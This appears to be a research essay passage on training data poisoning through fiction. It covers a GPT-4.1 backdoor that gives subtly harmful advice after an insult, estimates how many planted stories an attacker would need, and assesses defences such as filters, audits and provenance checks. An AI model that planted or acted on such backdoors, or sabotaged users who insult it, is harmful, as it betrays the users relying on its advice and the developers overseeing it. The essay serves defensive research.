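Geodesic measured which of two written options its models chose, but a model that picks the right option might still not act on it when given an email account and a goal. OpenAI's results look like an example of this, because the benefit was clear on the questions but not in the tasks. However, the tasks also involved situations unlike those in the documents, so it is unclear from these results whether the change in format or subject caused the difference.

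Documents can influence what models do in tasks. Anthropic's tests involve tasks, and Google DeepMind found that documents about Gemini improved its behaviour on most of four unfamiliar tests, two of which gave it tools. The team's first weeks of attempts brought no benefit and often seriously damaged the model's abilities, so an early negative result with one recipe isn't very strong evidence against the method. Google DeepMind's documents described Gemini by name, whereas OpenAI's were about invented AIs such as Astra. It would be easy to add a version of OpenAI's experiment that uses the model's own name instead.

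Researchers could isolate the effect of the format by turning each of Geodesic's questions into a task. For the question about designing a successor, for example, the model would get real training files to edit, and researchers would record its changes. If reading about good AIs improved the written answers but not the edits, the documents would have taught the model which answer sounds right. If it improved both, the documents probably helped little on OpenAI's tasks for another reason, such as the reasoning training or how much the tasks differed from the documents.

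Density and distance are the most plausible explanations for why the fiction failed, and comparing the four sets of texts would separate their effects at moderate cost. Geodesic estimates that fully training one of its models costs about $35,000. The final stage of that training used only one billion of the more than 550 billion tokens, and it was enough to change a base model's choices greatly.

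## Stories as a route for data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data so that the model acquires behaviour its developer didn't intend. If Anthropic can improve a model with stories about admirable AIs, someone else might be able to corrupt one with stories about treacherous advisers. The sabotage experiment in *Story Imprinting* came close to this by giving GPT-4.1 a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, in this case an insult. But the experimenters chose every document in the finetuning data and the model wasn't trained further, two advantages most attackers wouldn't have.

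### Who can add text, and what they want

An attacker's position determines how much of the data they can change and how much later training might undo the damage.

| Who adds the text | Stage they reach | How much they control | What training follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can publish online | Pretraining | Usually a tiny part | Everything else |
| A supplier of documents or example dialogues | Midtraining or finetuning | Possibly much of a small dataset | Some post-training, or none |
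| An employee or intruder at the developer | Any stage | Possibly a great deal | Depends on the stage |
| Someone who finetunes an open model and republishes it | An extra final stage | All of it | None |

The *Story Imprinting* experimenters were in the position described in the bottom row. Public concern is mostly about the top row, and getting text into a web collection seems feasible. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset.

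Attackers have different aims. A vandal may want a model to produce gibberish, and a criminal may want it to run a particular command. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, are concerned with secret loyalties, where a model covertly advances somebody's interests. Stories seem better suited to planting a disposition, such as a grudge or a preference, than to teaching a model one exact string, because a disposition can be expressed in different words each time. An attacker who wants a backdoor also needs the model to behave normally without the trigger, or the developer will notice a problem.

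### Harmful text that nobody planted

In 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described an accidental form of poisoning that he called self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns from articles and stories that powerful AIs will probably have bad goals and becomes more likely to adopt such goals itself. The people who write these texts often hope to prevent AIs from having bad goals.

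In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the idea still "pretty hypothetical". *Alignment Pretraining* supports it for base models, but its results after post-training were less consistent.

Accidental poisoning should be easier to deal with. The text is about AI, so a developer can find much of it by topic and remove it or outweigh it with other documents. The people who write it also won't change their methods to get past a filter. Asking them to stop would achieve little, because any one person's articles are a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in the training data. It would also discourage useful discussion of what could go wrong.

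Ordinary fiction might also do harm by accident. *Story Imprinting* raises the possibility that polite, knowledgeable human characters with undesirable habits could pass those habits on to the model during a developer's normal training. Because these characters are human, a search for text about AI wouldn't find the cause.

### What is distinctive about stories

The case for treating stories as a special risk rests on three claims: stories needn't mention AI, they needn't contain instructions to a model, and they can teach a model behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

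Experiments support the claim about AI well, at least for finetuning. The sabotage stories were about humans, and both models trained on them learned to sabotage. A filter that removes stories containing words such as "chatbot" would have kept all of these stories.

The stories also contained no instructions about how to behave. In related work on pretraining, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared poisoned text written as chat transcripts with ordinary prose that described the same behaviour. (They are a different team from the one that wrote documents about reward hacking.) After clean post-training, the prose had usually left the stronger backdoor, so poisoned text doesn't have to look like a chat. The team suggests that later chat training easily overwrites a pattern of replies but may not change a belief. However, their prose stated the rule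 outright, whereas a story only shows somebody following it.

The claim about conditional behaviour is well supported for 2,000 sabotage stories but less so for 100, because GPT-4.1 trained on only 100 hardly ever gave harmful advice in the stricter test with fixed messages. Even if an attacker might not care whether the models had learned to respond to hostility or just to swearing and capital letters, a developer would, because this determines which tests reveal the problem.

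Stories are not unique in this respect. *Story Imprinting* compares its result to what Betley and colleagues (2025) call inductive backdoors, which a model learns by generalising rather than memorising a trigger and a response. In the sabotage experiment, the insult and the bad advice appeared only in fiction about other people, so the model had to generalise from the stories to its own conversations.

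Owain Evans described a related finding to Zershaaneh Qureshi in a 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. His team finetuned a model on harmless preferences of Adolf Hitler's, such as his favourite soup and favourite composer. The model inferred whose preferences they were and began identifying as Hitler. According to the podcast's introduction, the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

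### Whether a reader would notice

Stories would also have to escape notice to be a good route for data poisoning. Draganov and colleagues show that poisoned data can be hard to recognise, though they used short answers instead of stories. They told one model to be fond of a public figure, a country or a religion and had it answer everyday questions. They then removed answers that seemed to refer to that figure, country or religion. Other models trained on the remaining answers still usually acquired the same fondness.

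Eleven defences that filtered or rewrote the data did not reliably stop this. One used a language model that was given the exact details of how the attack worked and what its target was. In the main tests, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. The experiment measured which favourites a model named, so it doesn't show that harmful conduct can spread this way and be as hard to detect.

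The sabotage stories should be much easier to catch, because in each one somebody visibly gives bad advice. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on several less subtle kinds of poison, including a dataset that gives a model a Hitler persona. Filters with inside knowledge of that attack caught every example. This is consistent with the podcast's warning, because an ordinary auditor wouldn't know what to look for, but it suggests that the hard part is guessing what the attack is rather than spotting it in the text.

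Stories that convey a preference through body language probably fall somewhere between these cases. Reese's fingers stopping on the keyboard would look innocent to nearly any reviewer. Stories with open misconduct raise suspicion most easily, but misconduct is so common in novels that a reviewer who sees one vindictive pharmacist has no reason to suspect poisoning.

### Does the number of stories matter, or their share?

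The 100 sabotage stories made up 1.7% of the finetuning data. Whether that is a small amount depends on which matters, the number of stories or their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, so the same 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data at the standard training length, but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor still worked about equally well at every model size with 250 documents, but it didn't work with 100.

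They found the same in finetuning, the stage at which *Story Imprinting* used its stories. On Llama 3.1 8B, a given number of poisoned examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

For a collection of N documents, the two interpretations of the *Story Imprinting* result are

stories needed = 100, if the number matters

stories needed = (100 / 6,000) × N, if the share matters

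A pretraining collection of 10 trillion tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each, has 10 billion documents. An attacker would need either 100 stories or about 167 million. One person could write 100 stories with a chatbot and publish them. At the same length, 167 million stories would total about 167 billion tokens, more than Hu, Hu and colleagues used to pretrain any of their models.

Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples mattered in their experiments. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones had as strong an effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. They point out that this conflicts with Souly and colleagues' finding.

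One possible explanation is that clean text weakens a backdoor only if it teaches the model a different response to the trigger. Suppose the trigger leads to bad behaviour in n training passages and to something harmless in m others. A model that simply learned these frequencies would respond badly with probability

p = n / (n + m)

A meaningless trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, so every document containing it is poisoned (m is zero and p is 1), however large the collection grows. A general fondness has no trigger, so any clean answer can counteract it, and the share of the data that expresses it should matter.

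The characters in the benign *Story Imprinting* stories stay polite throughout, so every insult in the finetuning data led to sabotage, and m in this simple formula was zero there too. The model's earlier training surely favored other responses to insults, which may be why the actual rate was 16% and not 100%. But people insult each other constantly on the web, and most people who are insulted don't respond with subtly dangerous advice. If 100 planted stories competed with a million passages in which an insulted person did something else, p would be 0.01%.

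The explanation is a conjecture, and the dilution results in *Story Imprinting* don't show whether it is correct. Adding pretraining-like text weakened transfer, and adding ordinary chats didn't prevent it, but the two tests differed in more than the added text.

A better test would keep the 100 sabotage stories and vary the other stories in the training data. One model would also train on many stories without insults, and another on the same number of stories in which an insulted helper keeps giving good advice. If only the stories with insults weakened the habit, an attacker on the open web would have to outweigh far more counterexamples than the finetuning result suggests.

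### Why the results don't carry over to the web

No one has yet planted stories in pretraining data and then tested whether the finished assistant picked up a character's habit. The three closest experiments each leave out an important part of this test.

| | *Story Imprinting* | Souly and colleagues | Hu, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 100 stories | 250 | 2,500 |
| Share of the data | 1.7% | 0.00016% for the largest model | 0.0005% |
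| Stage | Finetuning a finished assistant | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Behaviour | Varied bad advice after an insult | Gibberish after a fixed phrase | A fixed command after a fixed string |
| Later training | None | None in the main test | Finetuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
| Result | Harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users | The backdoor worked at every model size | The backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts |

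The 16% comes from a model trained only on stories of the same general kind, each written as the Assistant's reply. A model would train on web text long before it was trained to be the Assistant. In the *Story Imprinting* test on a base model, the stories did come before assistant training, but they were still concentrated and the habits were harmless.

Souly and colleagues used behaviours that a model can learn as a fixed association, such as producing nonsense after a certain phrase. Sabotage takes judgement, because the model has to recognise hostility and work out what would be bad advice about a mortgage or a fever. The researchers say that more complex behaviour may need more data. They didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

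Hu, Hu and colleagues did test whether a backdoor survives post-training. They pretrained small models, of up to 4 billion parameters, and turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the backdoor survived clean post-training and grew stronger with model size. Even the lowest dose had a weak effect, but the 1.4% in the table comes from a single run and counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Another run, with twenty times as much poison, scored only 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. The team doesn't know whether the result would hold with a midtraining phase or with behaviour more complex than repeating a fixed command.

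An earlier study gives some reason to expect that poisoning will last better for some behaviours than for others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises the study, in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data had effects that lasted through post-training for three of four aims: disrupting the model, changing its beliefs and making it reveal its prompt. The effects didn't last as well for the fourth aim, making the model comply with harmful requests, which most directly opposes safety training. Sabotaging users also conflicts with what post-training teaches, so it may not last as well either.

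A few hundred stories on the open web would therefore probably not reproduce the sabotage result. A small dataset from a careless or dishonest supplier is a more realistic danger, because 100 stories could be a noticeable share of it and the model might be trained less afterward.

### Checking where text comes from

Provenance checks record who wrote each document and how it reached the developer, so they don't depend on anyone recognising the poison. They are practical for midtraining and finetuning data, which come from fewer suppliers. For pretraining, Hu, Hu and colleagues suggest favouring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. This would narrow the range of training text, and would particularly reduce the share of amateur fiction, since much of it appears under pseudonyms.

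A trusted source such as Wikipedia can also be tampered with, and provenance records offer little protection against an employee who can alter them. Draganov and colleagues' results show that a model's hidden preference can pass into text that never mentions it, so developers who train on machine-written stories, even ones about good AIs, should check the model that wrote them as well as the stories themselves.

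### Filtering for conduct

A filter for stories would have to check what characters do. It might flag any scene in which a trusted adviser knowingly harms the person who asked for help, whether the adviser is a pharmacist or a robot. That would flag the sabotage stories, but it would also wrongly flag literature such as *Othello*, in which Iago betrays a man who trusts his advice.

Suppose such a filter catches 99% of poisoned stories and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a collection of 10 billion documents with 250 poisoned ones, it would remove about 247 of the poisoned documents along with about 100 million harmless ones. Only about one flagged document in 400,000 would be poisoned, and there would be far too many for people to review. The same filter would be more useful on a finetuning set of 6,000 stories, where it would flag about 60 harmless ones.

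Removing so much fiction could also make a model worse at recognising misconduct. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* makes this argument about removing text on AI, because that text contains much of what a model could learn about whether an AI's actions are good or bad. The commenter argues that a model trained without any discussion of reward hacking might cheat less often at first, but that training that rewarded the occasional cheat would be more likely to corrupt it. The same could be true of a model that had read no stories about betrayal.

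Developers could rewrite suspicious text instead of discarding it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training data as a defence against poisoning. However, paraphrasing did little to stop the attack by Draganov and colleagues, and a faithful paraphrase of the sabotage stories would still contain the sabotage. Correcting the bad advice would remove the danger, but it would also remove the plot.

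As a gentler option, a developer could put a description of the misconduct before each flagged story, so that the model expects it. The idea comes from research on inoculation prompting, in which requesting an unwanted behaviour during training makes a model learn less of it. This would keep the fiction in the collection, and wrongly flagging a harmless story would do less harm. Nobody has tested the method on stories yet.

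Filters could also look for patterns across many documents. Several hundred stories from unrelated authors in which an adviser is insulted and then takes revenge by giving bad advice would be suspicious, even though one such story would not be. Draganov and colleagues recommend audits of whole datasets for similar reasons. This kind of search is expensive, and it works only if the developer's summaries of the stories happen to record the detail they share.

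### Testing with many possible triggers

A behavioural audit tests the trained model, so it can detect poisoning even if nobody has found the poisoned text, but only if the tests include the trigger. An audit with only polite users would have found nothing wrong with the GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories.

If a trigger causes harmful advice in a fraction p of conversations, the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

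ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 16%, that is 18 conversations. An auditor who tried 200 situations, such as insults, flattery, deadlines and bereavement, would need 3,600 conversations. Repeating them with ten different system prompts would take 36,000. The repetition is worthwhile because some quirks in *Story Imprinting* appeared mainly when a prompt gave the Assistant a different personality. Automated tools make this practical. At a rate of 1%, however, each situation needs about 300 conversations, and a single harmful answer could be an ordinary mistake.

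The format of the test matters too. An auditor who relied on the fixed messages would have approved the same model.

Draganov and colleagues audited their own models in several ways. When they asked the models directly about favourites and loyalties, a judge noticed something odd in every evaluation of the simple attack and in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on models that showed the preference only after a trigger. An automated auditing tool hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones for either kind of attack.

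### Comparing the model with a clean one

A developer who finetunes a model can compare it with the version from before finetuning, which is clean if nobody poisoned the earlier stages. Running both on the same conversations shows where their behaviour differs. Draganov and colleagues also consider comparing the two models' internal activations promising, which might reveal a change even if no test includes the trigger.

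Harmless training also changes a model, as the neutral stories did, so a comparison would flag those changes too. Somebody would then have to decide which changes matter. Finetuning another copy on trusted data of the same kind would help separate the harmless changes from the harmful ones, but it requires another training run. If the poison were in the pretraining data, the clean model would have to be trained from scratch, which is affordable for a small research model but hardly for a leading commercial one.

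### Relying on later training

Post-training sometimes deactivates a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), finetuning on poisoned examples taught models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then deactivated the backdoor. But *Be Kind, Rewrite* cites work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors persisted through safety training, and Hu, Hu and colleagues found that theirs did too.

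Even when later training seems to work, the effect may not last. A forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that harmless finetuning moved post-trained models back toward their earlier rates of bad choices. In the paper's finetuning tests, those rates barely changed, so it is unclear how general the problem is.

Clean training can't correct a response that its data never triggers. If every user in the post-training data is polite, the model isn't trained to give good advice after an insult. Developers could add conversations in which users are abusive, grieving, flattering or impatient and the Assistant's advice stays sound. This would protect only against triggers that somebody has thought to include, but it takes little effort and would be worthwhile even without an attacker, because Kimi-K2.6 sometimes gave in to rude users before it was trained on any stories.

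Since no check on the data is certain to work, Hu, Hu and colleagues favour controlling what the finished system can do. A developer can limit an agent's permissions, screen its commands before they run and ask a person to approve risky ones, whatever triggered them. These measures work better for agents that run commands than for assistants that give advice. If a poisoned model recommends the wrong painkiller, there is no command to block, so a second model would have to check the advice, which adds to the cost of every answer.
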